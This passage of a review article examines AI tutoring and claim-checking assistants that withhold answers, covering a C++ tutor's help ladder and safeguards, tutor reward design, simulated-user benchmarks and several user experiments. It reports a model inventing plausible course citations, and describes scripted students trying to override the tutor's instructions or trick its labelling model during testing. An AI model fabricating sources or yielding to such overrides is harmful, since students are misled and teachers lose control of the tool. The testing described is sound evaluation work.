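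The limit refers to a help ladder with eight rungs. The right-hand column below applies the rungs to a made-up example, a loop that reads one item past the end of a list.

| Rung | Help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement, with no new content | Loops like this trip up a lot of people |
| H1 | Restating or clarifying the problem | The loop should visit each item once and then stop |
| H2 | Pointing to a concept, slide or definition | The slide on how C++ numbers the items in a list |
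| H3 | A leading question about the very next step | Which position does the loop read on its last pass? |
| H4 | The approach in words, without code | Work out the last position that exists and compare it with the last one the loop reads |
| H5 | A worked example of a different problem | A complete loop that counts the vowels in a word |
| H6 | An outline of the code with key lines blank | The loop, with its stopping condition left out |
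| H7 | The full working solution | The corrected program |

For every student message, an ordinary piece of software called the policy core sets the highest rung that the reply may reach. It contains no language model and never reads the student's words. It works from the student's records, by these rules:

- A student with low mastery of a topic gets a higher ceiling, and a student with high mastery gets a lower one, so that they have to struggle productively. If a question touches several topics, the student's weakest topic sets the ceiling.
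- If the student has shown some code and wants help with it, the ceiling is at least H4. Someone with a bug in their program usually understands the concept and is stuck on carrying it out.
- During an exam on a topic, the ceiling on that topic drops almost to zero.
- An instructor can switch on an "explain mode" that allows full solutions, though never during an exam.
- Restrictions for bad conduct come last, so nothing can lift them.

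Students can't edit their own records, so they can't raise the ceiling by pleading, claiming to have permission or trying to override the tutor's instructions. Their messages can still have some effect, because a small language model labels each one, and a "contains code" label can raise the ceiling to H4. But H4 allows no code, so a student gains very little by tricking the model into applying that label.

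The mastery rule fits Kalyuga's evidence that guidance can hold back people who know more. Pisan cites Kapur's productive failure as the reason for making strong students struggle, but the tutor fits that theory less well. Kapur's method gives everyone the full explanation afterwards, while Pisan's tutor never reaches H7, the top of the ladder, on its own. A student who struggles and fails may never see the solution unless the instructor switches on explain mode or goes over the problem in class.

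### One request on its way through the system

In a hypothetical case that follows the steps of Pisan's system, a student who has done well on arrays (C++'s basic lists) pastes in the faulty loop, says the assignment is due in an hour, and demands the corrected line.

1. The system checks that the course hasn't exceeded its spending limit and that the student isn't in the middle of an exam.
2. The small labelling model classifies the message as a demand for a solution, notes the topic and notes that it contains code. It can return only labels from a fixed list, so even a message that fools it can't pass any new instructions to the rest of the system.
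3. After a check on conduct, a search of the course materials finds the slide on how C++ numbers the items in an array.
4. The policy core looks up the student's record. High mastery would put the ceiling at, say, H2, but the pasted code lifts it to H4. The blunt demand doesn't count against the student.
5. Another check confirms that the student has passed the earlier topics that this one depends on. If not, a short exam would come first.
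6. A second small model suggests one teaching move, such as asking for a prediction. It can shape how the reply opens, but it can't raise the ceiling.
7. The main model receives the limit and the suggestion, and drafts a reply. The draft explains that the student wrote "less than or equal" where the loop needs "less than".
8. A code detector scans the draft. This is a fixed set of rules with no language model in it, so persuasion has no effect on it. It would cut out even a fragment of C++ at this ceiling, but the draft is plain English and goes through.
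9. Because the student is asking about code and the ceiling forbids any, the system treats the turn as risky and calls the judge, a separate language model. The judge sees the limit, the draft and the course slide. It doesn't see the student's message, so the deadline can't sway it. It returns "revise", with the reason that the draft names the exact bug.
10. The main model tries once more, with that reason in hand, and now asks which position the loop reads on its last pass and how many items the array holds.
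11. The student gets this second reply. Had it tripped the code detector, the system would have sent a prepared pointer to the relevant material.

The judge can also block a reply outright, but Pisan strongly prefers revision, because a student who meets too many refusals will go back to an ordinary chatbot that gives the whole answer at once. For the same reason, Pisan doesn't try to make it impossible to extract an answer from the tutor. A determined student can always retype the problem somewhere else, so Pisan aims to make the tutor the easiest place to get help.

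Much of this would be hard to copy in an assistant for checking claims. A fixed rule can easily recognise code, but the verdict on traction can be the single word "no", or be implied by a sentence such as "you might ask why only clinics recommend it". Pisan's detector misses answers in plain prose by design, so an assistant for claims would have to rely on the judge for nearly everything. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about back pain also has no exam record in lateral reading, so the policy core would have no trustworthy data for computing a ceiling.

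### Four acceptance tests

Pisan set four conditions that the tutor had to meet before a change could go live:

- No solution code reaches the student in a set of attempts to extract it.
- When students honestly ask for help with code, the judge sends back at most 5% of the replies for revision. If the system blocks even one such reply or the detector cuts it, the tutor fails.
- Under pressure, at least 95% of replies stay at or below the ceiling and leak no code. A stronger model, the auditor, scores them afterwards.
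- No one passes an exam by manipulating the system or because the grader broke down.

The tests used four scripted students: one was honest and stuck, one kept demanding code, one made up excuses and permissions, and one tried to override the tutor's instructions. Each run sent about two dozen messages through the live system and cost less than a dollar.

The tutor met the conditions on leaked solutions and on exams, which fixed software checks could verify. The other two took several rounds:

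| Run | Replies to honest requests sent back (limit 5%) | Replies within the ceiling under pressure (minimum 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54%, or about 77% after correction |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

In the first run, the tutor seemed too strict with honest students and too generous with dishonest ones. Half of the apparent breaches were false positives, because the auditor hadn't received the course materials that the live judge had seen and so treated every legitimate citation as invented. The real breaches were mostly scraps of code, such as a function's opening line or a template with blanks, which the detector had let through as harmless. A stricter setting for turns that allow no code fixed this.

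The judge's treatment of honest requests was harder to explain until Pisan made it record a reason for each verdict. These reasons showed that the judge was often right. In some cases the draft had exceeded the ceiling, and the H4 rule exists because that ceiling was too low to allow any useful help with a bug. In two-thirds of the cases that remained after the second run, the main model had invented a citation. It had been instructed to ground every claim about the course in retrieved material, so when the search found nothing relevant, it made up a plausible source. Pisan changed the instruction so that the model cites a source only if the search has returned it.

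The last kind of excess help was the one in the example above, where the model followed the ban on code but gave away the bug in a sentence. Pisan calls the sequence an "over-help ladder", which runs from plain leaks to subtler ones that became visible only after the plain ones were gone. This finding could help developers of other coaching assistants, because an assistant that has stopped stating answers may still give them away, and a test that looks only for the answer itself won't detect this.

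The perfect scores in the final run are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the 24 messages had been a random sample of real student messages, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The sample wasn't random, because Pisan repaired the tutor after it failed on a small set of scripts and then retested it on the same scripts. The final run therefore shows that the repairs worked on those cases. The judge and the auditor are also language models and make mistakes, as the first run showed.

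The larger gap, which Pisan acknowledges, is that no human student took part and nobody measured learning. The tutor withholds answers as specified, but whether students learn more as a result is unknown. Pisan plans a controlled study with a test two weeks after a course unit, taken without the tutor. It would compare students with no tutor, students with this tutor and students with this tutor in explain mode. Comparing the two tutor groups matters most here, because it would separate the effect of withholding from the effect of having a tutor at all.

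### Training a model to teach

Pisan used commercial models as they came. The alternative is to change the model, so that withholding no longer runs against its training.

*LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning* (2024) describes how Google trained a model to follow a developer's or teacher's description of the teaching behaviour they want, which it calls pedagogical instruction following. Each training conversation opened with such a description, and the model was rewarded for following it. The team chose this approach over a single definition of good teaching because a teacher of ten-year-olds and a university lecturer want different things. Expert raters preferred LearnLM to the general models of the day, with average preference strengths of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM started from. Later models have replaced all four, and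 the raters were judging how the teaching looked, which may differ from what a pupil would have learned. Google later built Guided Learning on LearnLM.

Pisan borrowed the idea of giving a model a new teaching instruction each turn but did not train it. Other researchers have used example dialogues to train a model to ask questions. A model trained this way may be better at withholding answers when a student insists, but a teacher can't read its policy or change it for a single class. A teacher can read and change an instruction, but the model may not follow it.

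Example dialogues have another weakness: they show a model what a tutor's replies look like without showing whether the replies worked. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries things out and a score strengthens whatever did well. Their tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a simulated student, which is another language model. Afterwards the simulated student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the solve rate, *s*. Judge models also read the conversation and either accept it as good teaching (*a* = 1) or reject it (*a* = 0), for example because the tutor gave away the answer. The tutor's reward is

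*r* = *s* + (*a* − 1) × *λ*,

where *λ* is a penalty that the researchers choose. If the judges accept the conversation, the reward is simply the solve rate. If they reject it, the tutor loses *λ*.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a tutor that states the answer has a solve rate of 0.9, but the judges always reject it. A tutor that gives substantial hints has a solve rate of 0.6, and the judges mistake its hints for leaks one time in five. A tutor that offers only encouragement and vague pointers has a solve rate of 0.4, and the judges never reject it.

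| Penalty *λ* | States the answer | Substantial hints | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Training favours the tutor that gives hints only if the penalty for leaking answers is between about 0.4 and 1. A lower penalty favours the tutor that leaks, and a higher one favours the tutor that never gives anything away and isn't much use. The researchers don't know this range in advance, so they trained tutors at several penalties and measured how much problem-solving success each one lost in exchange for less leakage. Their tutor was small, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and learned without any human-written teaching examples. It performed about as well as much larger commercial tutors, including LearnLM.

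A high solve rate doesn't necessarily show learning, because the simulated student retries the same problem with the conversation still available and can succeed by copying from it. For a human, this would be assisted performance at best. A reward for learning would need a new problem and a student working only from memory of the lesson. A language model is a poor stand-in for that student because it may have already known how to solve the problem, and it doesn't forget the lesson over time as a person does.

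### Benchmarks with simulated users

Most people never switch on a learning mode, so assistants' default behavior also matters. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how far assistants support people's control over their own lives. It has six dimensions, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Language models write the users' messages and score the replies. The 20 models tested showed low to moderate support overall, and encouraging learning was among the lowest-scoring dimensions.

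Those models are now out of date, and a low score on this dimension isn't always a fault. An assistant that just hands over the result fails a user who asked for help understanding something, but by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules it does well if the user only wanted the result. A benchmark that rewards encouragement to learn therefore has to identify correctly, in each of its messages, which of the two the user wants.

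Deng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fixing in advance what each user wants. PersonaChatBench has 806 tasks in six areas, from health to travel planning, and gives each task to several simulated users. Each user follows a private card that describes their needs and manner. The assistant never sees the card and has to infer the needs from the conversation. A judge model scores each need 1 if the assistant meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it misses it, counting only needs that the user has expressed and the assistant has had a chance to address. The benchmark scores the correctness of the task result separately.

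In mathematics, some of the simulated students want hints first, so that they can try the problem themselves, and others want a demonstration first. On matched problems, the assistants' average score for satisfying these preferences was 86.6% with demonstration-first students and 75.3% with hint-first students. All 20 assistants scored higher with the demonstration-first students. The 11.3-point gap is the same size when the comparison includes only problems on which every conversation reached a correct conclusion, so mathematical errors don't explain it.

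One case with GPT-6 Luna shows what the lower score means. Two students each had to find a sum, and both got it right, so a test that checked only the answer would have found no difference between them. The student who wanted a demonstration saw an example and then applied it, but the one who wanted hints received the whole setup of the problem and had only the final calculation left to do.

An average of 75.3 is still fairly high, which suggests that today's assistants usually notice a request for hints and partly honour it. They tend to give too much help, as *AI Assistants Overassist* also found, but by a moderate amount. The differences between models are larger. Across all the mathematics students' needs, the best assistant, GPT-6 Astra, scored 91.3 and the weakest, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 58.0. A school's choice of model could therefore matter as much as the wording of its prompt.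 Skill at mathematics isn't a reliable guide to that choice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar scores on both the problems (95.2 and 95.3) and the students' needs (85.3 and 86.6). Qwen 3.8 solved more problems than either (97.8) but scored about the same on needs (85.7).

Each card combines several traits, so the gap between hint-first and demonstration-first students may be partly due to other differences between them. In mathematics, unlike the other areas, each student also wrote their own opening message, so the conversations started differently. An automated audit found that the simulated users stuck to their cards and facts in 95.7% of conversations, averaged over the five areas where it gave a verdict. Deng and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't make them equivalent to people.

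Simulated users lack the human behavior that matters most when testing coaching. A real student may want hints on Sunday afternoon and the answer by Sunday night, but a simulated one will keep wanting hints for as long as its instructions require it. Simulated users don't resent a question, switch to another chatbot or close the tab unless instructed to, so they can't be used to measure how much withholding people will tolerate. They also can't be used to estimate how many people want hints, because the designers decide how many simulated users do. They are most useful for checking cheaply, before any pupil is involved, whether an assistant follows its developers' instructions.

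## Single-session experiments on checking claims with a coaching assistant

Bink and colleagues ran an experiment with 261 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some of them used a coaching assistant that never gives the answer. All participants could stop whenever they liked, unlike simulated users.

### A copilot next to a wrong answer

Each participant had one medical question to answer with yes or no. It was whether traction helps low back pain, whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, or whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Bink and colleagues took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which gave yes for melatonin and no for the other two. Chance decided which question each person got, and which of three search pages:

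- Plain search was an ordinary list of ten results. Participants typed their own searches and could open any page.
- The overview version added an AI-written summary above the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it from the results' short extracts, but with instructions to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the medical question itself.
- The copilot version had the same results and the same wrong overview, plus a chatbot at the side of the page. It introduced itself as a Digital Literacy Copilot and taught lateral reading and Caulfield's four moves.

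The planted error was meant to expose over-reliance, since anyone who copied the overview would get the question wrong. Before collecting data, Bink and colleagues predicted that people with the copilot would answer correctly more often, feel more confident, open more results and run more searches, but the results supported none of these predictions.

| | Plain search (88 people) | Overview (81 people) | Overview and copilot (92 people) |
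|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Mean number of searches | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

With topic and familiarity held constant, the wrong overview cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of the odds with plain search. It barely changed participants' confidence, so the group that did worst was about as sure of its answers as the group that did best.

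Accuracy depended even more on the question than on the search page. Participants were right 89.4% of the time on melatonin, 41.7% on antioxidants and 32.6% on traction. On each question, most participants answered yes, which was correct only for melatonin. The search results led them toward that answer. Roughly 39% of the extracts gave only a yes and 19% gave only a no. Bink and colleagues found that 56.0% of the first clicks after each search went to an extract with only a yes and 1.8% to one with only a no.

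This is awkward for anyone teaching people to check claims, because "see what other sites say" is poor advice if the user then counts heads. On traction, a person who dutifully opened five results and went with the majority would probably have got the question wrong. (They'd also have had some excuse, since traction seems to help some patients with nerve pain.)

### How the chat displaced reading

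Using the copilot was optional, but 89 of the 92 people who had it sent at least one message, and 92% started there before searching. They averaged 5.35 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Participants had signed up for a study that Bink and colleagues expected to take seven minutes, including the consent form and questionnaire, for a flat £1. The average conversation took almost half of that time, at 3.08 minutes from first message to last.

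The share of people who opened a result fell from 85.2% to 64.2% with the overview alone, and to 42.4% when the copilot was added, meaning that most people opened none. A simple test comparing the last two figures gives a *z* of about 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The planned comparison of page visits hid this. Bink and colleagues report averages of 2.00, 1.88 and 1.62 pages for the three groups and no significant difference between them. But these averages seem to leave out everybody who opened nothing. The numbers of people who opened a result were 75, 52 and 39, and

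75 × 2.00 + 52 × 1.88 + 39 × 1.62 ≈ 311,

which is the total number of clicks in the experiment. Spread over everyone in each group, the averages become 1.70, 1.21 and 0.69 pages. People with the copilot opened well under half as many pages as people with plain search.

Of the participants who opened at least one result, 62.0% answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. Bink and colleagues conclude that chatting took up time participants would otherwise have spent exploring the results, and that this limited their accuracy.

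This explanation is plausible. If opening a page raised a person's chance of being right by 22 points, and 42.8% of the group stopped opening pages, the group's accuracy would fall by roughly 9 points (0.428 × 22), compared with the 13.7-point gap between the copilot and plain search. But 22 points is probably too high, because people with plain search opened more pages and also had no wrong overview to mislead them, and people who open pages may be more careful to begin with.

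Participants showed more attention to checking sources in their conversations with the copilot than in their clicks. One told it, "I would check quite a few different sites". Others described searching for the source separately, putting an exact phrase in quotation marks, or skipping sponsored links. One treated a secure web address as a sign that a site could be trusted, a mistake a tutor could correct. Bink and colleagues counted 185 messages about judging sources, as many as the messages in which people stated what they wanted to know. Yet more than half of the group never opened a page, perhaps because explaining to a chatbot how they would check a claim felt much like having checked it.

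The copilot had access only to what a participant typed into the chat, not to their searches, clicks or results. It couldn't detect that someone had talked for three minutes and read nothing, point to the third result on the screen, or warn that the overview above it looked doubtful. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, one historian got stuck after typing a site's name as separate words. The copilot could have helped her only once she had worked out that her search was the problem.

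The browser extension in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) flags possible fallacies in online comments and suggests searches that the reader can start from the same page. In a study with 18 people, some found that the suggestions matched what they already had in mind and made searching easier. The extension also left participants more cynical about the comments, but that doesn't mean they judged them better, and the sample is too small to settle much.

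### Whether the copilot helped

Bink and colleagues write that people with the copilot "matched baseline levels", meaning those of plain search, even though they saw the incorrect overview. They suggest that the coaching may have protected people from being misled. Neither the match with plain search nor the protective effect is firmly established.

The copilot group was 13.7 points less accurate than the plain-search group (*p* = .043). That would pass the usual threshold of .05, but Bink and colleagues were testing four predictions, so they had appropriately divided the threshold by four, to .0125, and the difference missed it. Missing the threshold means only that the experiment couldn't rule out chance, and it isn't evidence that the groups were equally accurate. A 95% confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about half a point in the copilot's favour to 28 points against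 it. To show that the groups matched, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest gap, in either direction, that they would treat as negligible, and then find that the whole interval fell within those limits.

Plain search is also the wrong comparison for judging the copilot, since the two groups differed in two ways. One had a misleading overview and a copilot, and the other had neither. The copilot's own effect appears when it is set against the overview alone, and there it was ahead by nine points. Percentages and group sizes give 48 correct answers out of 92 and 35 out of 81, or 83 out of 173 together, so the test is short:

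- The difference is 0.522 − 0.432 = 0.090.
- Its standard error is √[0.480 × 0.520 × (1/92 + 1/81)] = 0.076.
- Dividing the first by the second gives *z* ≈ 1.2.

The usual minimum for statistical significance is a *z* of 1.96. If the copilot had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about one time in four. The regression by Bink and colleagues, which adjusts for topic, gives the copilot a somewhat larger lead, but judging by its standard errors, a direct test would probably not reach significance there either.

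The lead may be real, but this experiment was too small to confirm it. Detecting a true difference of nine points 80% of the time would take about 480 people in each group, over five times as many as either group had.

In Bink and colleagues' study, each additional conversation turn multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23, but the link was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.61, *p* = .105). They still write that longer conversations went with more correct answers, and take this to mean that staying with the coaching "enhances performance". Even a significant link wouldn't show that the extra turns improved people's answers, because patient people may both chat for longer and think harder about the question.

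Another problem with that analysis is that Bink and colleagues excluded conversations that lasted a single turn. In those, participants asked the medical question, learned that the copilot would only help them find the answer themselves, and left. The estimate therefore describes coaching only for people willing to put up with it. Many who stayed also complained that they had wanted an answer.

Bink and colleagues also interpret the copilot group's slightly lower confidence favorably, suggesting that the copilot made people more aware of how little they knew. But the difference was a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant (*p* = .298). If this were the explanation, confidence should have dropped mainly among the people who were wrong.

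The experiment can't settle whether coaching beats answering, because no group had an accurate answer engine. The overview was wrong every time it answered the question directly. These conditions were about as favourable to coaching as possible, but the copilot's advantage was still uncertain. An accurate overview would presumably have lifted most people well above 52% on a yes-or-no question. The experiment also had no group that used the copilot without the overview, so it can't show how the copilot affects ordinary searching.

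The experiment also had no later test, so it could not observe any benefit on later claims. It measured *c* from the calculation of when coaching's benefits outweigh the extra time it takes, where *c* is the extra time today. A copilot that taught people something useful for next month could produce the same first-day results as one that taught them nothing.

### Advice that consists of a question

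A second experiment varied the form of the help and used a much simpler task. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, paid 98 people $12 each to judge 40 short factual claims over about an hour. The claims, each with evidence from Wikipedia, came from a collection written by players of a game. Participants first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence. They could then submit that answer, or ask for advice and revise it. They asked for advice 77.1% of the time. After submitting, they immediately learned whether they were right.

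The advice came in eight styles with five claims each, and the researchers wrote most of it by hand. One claim was that Phil Knight created ASICS, and the evidence was that he co-founded Nike. The Socratic advisor left this out and only asked, "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" When the claim was that the Great Wall of China consists of reinforced concrete, the advisor reasoned step by step that the wall had to withstand only swords and spears, that it probably predated modern machines, and that builders then mostly used stone or packed earth.

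The baseline style, which Sabouri and colleagues call "Oracle" and describe as the direct manner of current AI systems, gave the key evidence in a plain sentence but usually left the reader to decide whether the claim was true. For example, someone checking the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta would read that he was born in Narrows, a small farming community in Georgia, and would still have to conclude that the claim is false. The style is therefore closer to the explanation-only design that Gajos and Mamykina tested in their meal experiment than to an answer engine that gives a verdict.

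Across all styles, accuracy rose from 56.1% before advice to 72.3% after it. The styles that matter most for coaching came out like this:

| Style of advice | Extra time per claim, compared with direct information | Accuracy after advice, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Direct information | (baseline) | Clear improvement |
| Step-by-step explanation | 11.7 seconds | Clear improvement, 21.6 points |
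| Socratic question | 18.3 seconds | No improvement (*p* = .57) |
| Competing interpretations, posed as questions | 19.4 seconds, not significant | Improvement not significant (*p* = .064) |

The Socratic question is about six words long, so people presumably spent the additional 18 seconds thinking rather than reading, but this did little to improve their answers. They revised their answers less often after Socratic questions than after any other style. When they did, revisions towards the truth outnumbered those away from it by only 6.7% of the total, compared with 55.8% after direct information. Sabouri and colleagues say that Socratic questioning often led people to incorrect answers, but a small positive balance is better described as guessing. Their explanation, that people who couldn't answer the question had no reason to change their minds, is convincing.

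Confidence nevertheless rose after every style, Socratic questions included. An unanswered question left people surer of themselves and no more accurate.

*It Matters How You Say It* contradicts itself on which style helped most. The abstract and the accuracy results rank step-by-step explanation first, with a gain of 21.6 points, but that ranking gives no figure for direct information. The passage on preferences and a figure caption both state that direct information produced the largest gains. The data on revisions also favour direct information, which led people to revise most often and had the best balance of revisions towards the truth against revisions away from it. The 21.6 points measure the improvement over participants' own first answers. The experiment doesn't establish that explaining the steps improved accuracy more than just giving the fact, so the 11.7 extra seconds may have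 added no accuracy.

All of these comparisons rest on five claims per style of advice. Each claim always came with the same style, so nobody saw the ASICS claim with direct information or the Great Wall claim with a Socratic question. If the five Socratic claims happened to involve obscure facts, Socratic questioning would look worse than it is. Having 98 participants makes it fairly certain that other people would react to those five claims in the same way, but doesn't show how anyone would react to five different ones. Rotating the styles across claims would have solved the problem. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

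A second difficulty is that 26 of the 40 claims were false. A participant who marked every claim false would have scored 65%, higher than the 56.1% that people scored unaided. Any advice that makes people more suspicious could therefore raise their scores without improving their judgment.

This may be why even deliberately bad advice seemed to work. One style mixed the evidence with nonsense, as in a note describing the noble gases as generous members of high society, and accuracy rose by 17.7 points. Another left out the crucial detail, and accuracy rose by 13.2 points. Sabouri and colleagues consider that people may scrutinise a claim harder when they notice that the advisor is dubious, but acknowledge that a general lean towards "false" is the simpler explanation. The nonsense style has an even simpler explanation, because the note about noble gases also included the evidence the reader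 needed, that they are odourless, colourless and not very reactive.

### Questions that contain the evidence

An earlier experiment found the reverse, that an AI's questions improved judgment more than its explanations did. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. One group got no feedback, one got an AI's explanation of why a statement was or wasn't valid, and one got the same kind of information phrased as a question. The AI was always correct. The group that got questions recognised logically flawed statements significantly better than either of the other groups.

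Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page in its design guidance for AI products, reproduces one of the items. The statement is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, and the reason given is that Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill in Britain means no other government action could succeed.

The question about the Equality Bill picks out the weak step and restates it so that the weakness is obvious, leaving the user only to say no. The Socratic advisor's question, "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", also points towards the relevant gap. Unlike the first question, though, it doesn't include the evidence, so a person who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike can't answer it. In terms of Pisan's help ladder, the Socratic advisor offered a leading question without the necessary background, while the question about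 the Equality Bill comes close to giving the solution away.

The tasks also differ. The statement contains everything a person needs to judge whether its conclusion follows, so a good question can be enough. Checking a factual claim usually requires outside information, which reflection can't supply. The Equality Bill in one item, for example, became the Equality Act 2010, which was still law when Danry and colleagues published their results. A user could follow the AI's question, correctly reject the reasoning, and still wrongly believe that Britain had repealed the act. They would have needed a search to correct that error.

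A third possible reason for the gain, which also makes the results of Sabouri and colleagues hard to interpret, is that the questions made users more suspicious of every statement. People mostly hear "Does it follow that...?" when the conclusion doesn't follow, so the question may put users on guard even when the statement is sound. They would then catch more bad arguments but also reject more good ones. Danry and colleagues report their gain for flawed statements, but accuracy on sound statements matters just as much for deciding whether the questions improved people's reasoning or only made them more suspicious.

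Using an AI that is always correct also makes the test easier than real use, because its questions always point in a useful direction. A real assistant would sometimes ask a leading question about a sound argument, and a user who has learned that questions signal flaws would wrongly conclude that the argument is flawed. Microsoft's page recommends the technique for reducing over-reliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

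MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project page that lists 210 participants, also reports that the questions increased people's desire to verify information with further sources. The copilot experiment is a reason to be cautious about this apparently good result, because people there talked readily about checking and then opened fewer pages. People can easily say they want to check, particularly when checking isn't part of the study's task.

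Two of the researchers, Danry and Maes, have since become less enthusiastic about this kind of help. In *Augmenting Intuition* (2026), they still call prompts for reflection effective, but object that the prompts take effort, interrupt people's work and don't directly improve the intuitions behind most judgments. The last objection matters for claims people see online, because they see most of them for only a few seconds.

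### A dialogue that ends in a verdict

A coaching assistant can also ask its questions first and give the answer afterwards, an order consistent with Kapur's research on productive failure. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested such a chatbot with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The misinformation consisted of real photographs with false captions. One photo came from a 2020 parade for President Trump in Amish Ohio, but its caption claimed that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

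The chatbot led people through five steps, asking a question at each one and responding to the answer. In the first four, people considered in turn whether the picture fitted the caption, whether the evidence fitted it, who was behind the claim, and how good the surrounding evidence was. In the fifth, the chatbot summarized the findings and only then said whether the claim was true, false or misleading, and why. Other participants got a written explanation, only links, or no correction.

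Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group showed the largest improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but the effect was tiny, at 0.097 standard deviations (*p* = .023). A random person from the chatbot group would do better than a random person from a group without that benefit about 53 times in 100. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 1,700 people per group, so if Bink and colleagues' copilot helped about this much, their experiment had almost no chance of detecting it.

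It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the questions, because the chatbot also gave a verdict with reasons, and people could have learned from that alone. The chatbot had the largest of three small effects, but that doesn't show that the conversation added anything to the written explanation. All three kinds of correction reduced willingness to share false claims by about 0.12 standard deviations, so a handful of links worked about as well on this measure as a five-step dialogue and took users far less effort.

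Some participants may also not have reached the verdict. Jaidka and colleagues report that 1,022 of the 1,037 people assigned to the chatbot used it, but they counted anyone who had at least one exchange. Their logs contain 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, or about 3.4 messages each. Someone who answered a question at each of the first four steps would have sent four messages before the summary, so many conversations seem to have stopped early. People who left halfway put in the effort of answering questions but didn't get the explanation. The effect may be larger among those who finished than the small average suggests, although those people were probably also more motivated.

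The quality of the chatbot's verdicts is also unknown. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, conducted the live conversations by following a script that Jaidka and colleagues modelled on the method of Sniffer, a system built to detect real images with false captions. Sniffer classified 88.4% of cases correctly on a standard benchmark, but that score doesn't apply to a different model.

Conversation itself may even make people worse at judging claims. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Some participants received political information from a chatbot, while others read the same content as a static list. The chatbot's users were more confident and believed they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The chatbot didn't coach its users, so the result isn't direct evidence against coaching assistants,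 but it does make it risky to judge a coaching session by how much users feel they've learned.

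## Follow-up experiments with the assistant taken away

Researchers test whether a session with an assistant taught a lasting skill by taking the assistant away, waiting, and then asking people to judge both claims from the session and new ones. Right answers on the old claims suggest that people remember the corrections. They may get the new claims right because they learned a better way of judging claims, but also because of prior knowledge or luck.

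To rule out prior knowledge and luck, the researchers also need a comparison group that answers the same new questions. A score of 60% suggests that the assistant helped only if the comparison group scores lower. If that group did nothing beforehand, researchers may credit the assistant with effects that any fifteen minutes of thinking about claims would have had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) therefore proposes two comparison groups, one that practises in some other way and one that gets no extra practice. It also proposes deciding at random who may use the tool in the delayed test, to separate the lasting effect of the practice from the help the tool gives during the test.

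### Althea ten days later

Churina and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their fact-checking system, Althea, and 961 American adults. They randomly assigned 640 of them to the first three conditions below and recruited the other 321 later for the fourth:

- Guided evidence. People chose among Althea's four buttons and gave their own view after each batch of evidence.
- Summary. People saw Althea's verdict first, with its sources and a professional fact-checker's rating.
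- Unrelated news. People read other articles and checked nothing.
- Self-search. People got a claim and its source, and looked into it however they liked.

The claims included a true one, that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson, and a false one, that China was developing a humanoid pregnancy robot. Participants could judge each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. A typical session took 14 minutes.

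| Correct answers | Guided evidence | Summary | Unrelated news | Self-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the session | 83.5% | 84.0% | 59.1% | 73.2% |
| Ten days later, old claims | 58.3% | 57.5% | 49.3% | not tested |
| Ten days later, new claims | 58.7% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 77.1% |

Both versions of Althea initially put people about one standard deviation ahead of the unrelated-news group, which is a very large effect. Some of the corrections lasted, since roughly a third of that lead remained on the old claims. Among people who returned for the second session, the guided-evidence group's lead fell from 26 points to nine.

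Neither version of Althea left any measurable benefit on new claims. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for guided evidence from about 5 points better than unrelated news to 11 points worse. This interval allows for a small lasting gain, but rules out anything close to the 24 points people gained while Althea was helping them.

Churina and colleagues describe guided evidence as the condition without a verdict, but Althea gives several in their sample conversation. After the participant comments on the source of the Duolingo claim, Althea gives a provisional decision of "Not Enough Evidence". When the participant asks for fact-checks, it passes on a rating of "True" from Snopes. The summary group could also use the buttons, and its members used an average of 3.12 of five kinds of checking, compared with 3.99 in the guided-evidence group. The two conditions differed mainly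 in whether the verdict came first, so their similar results are weak evidence of what would happen if an assistant actually withheld it.

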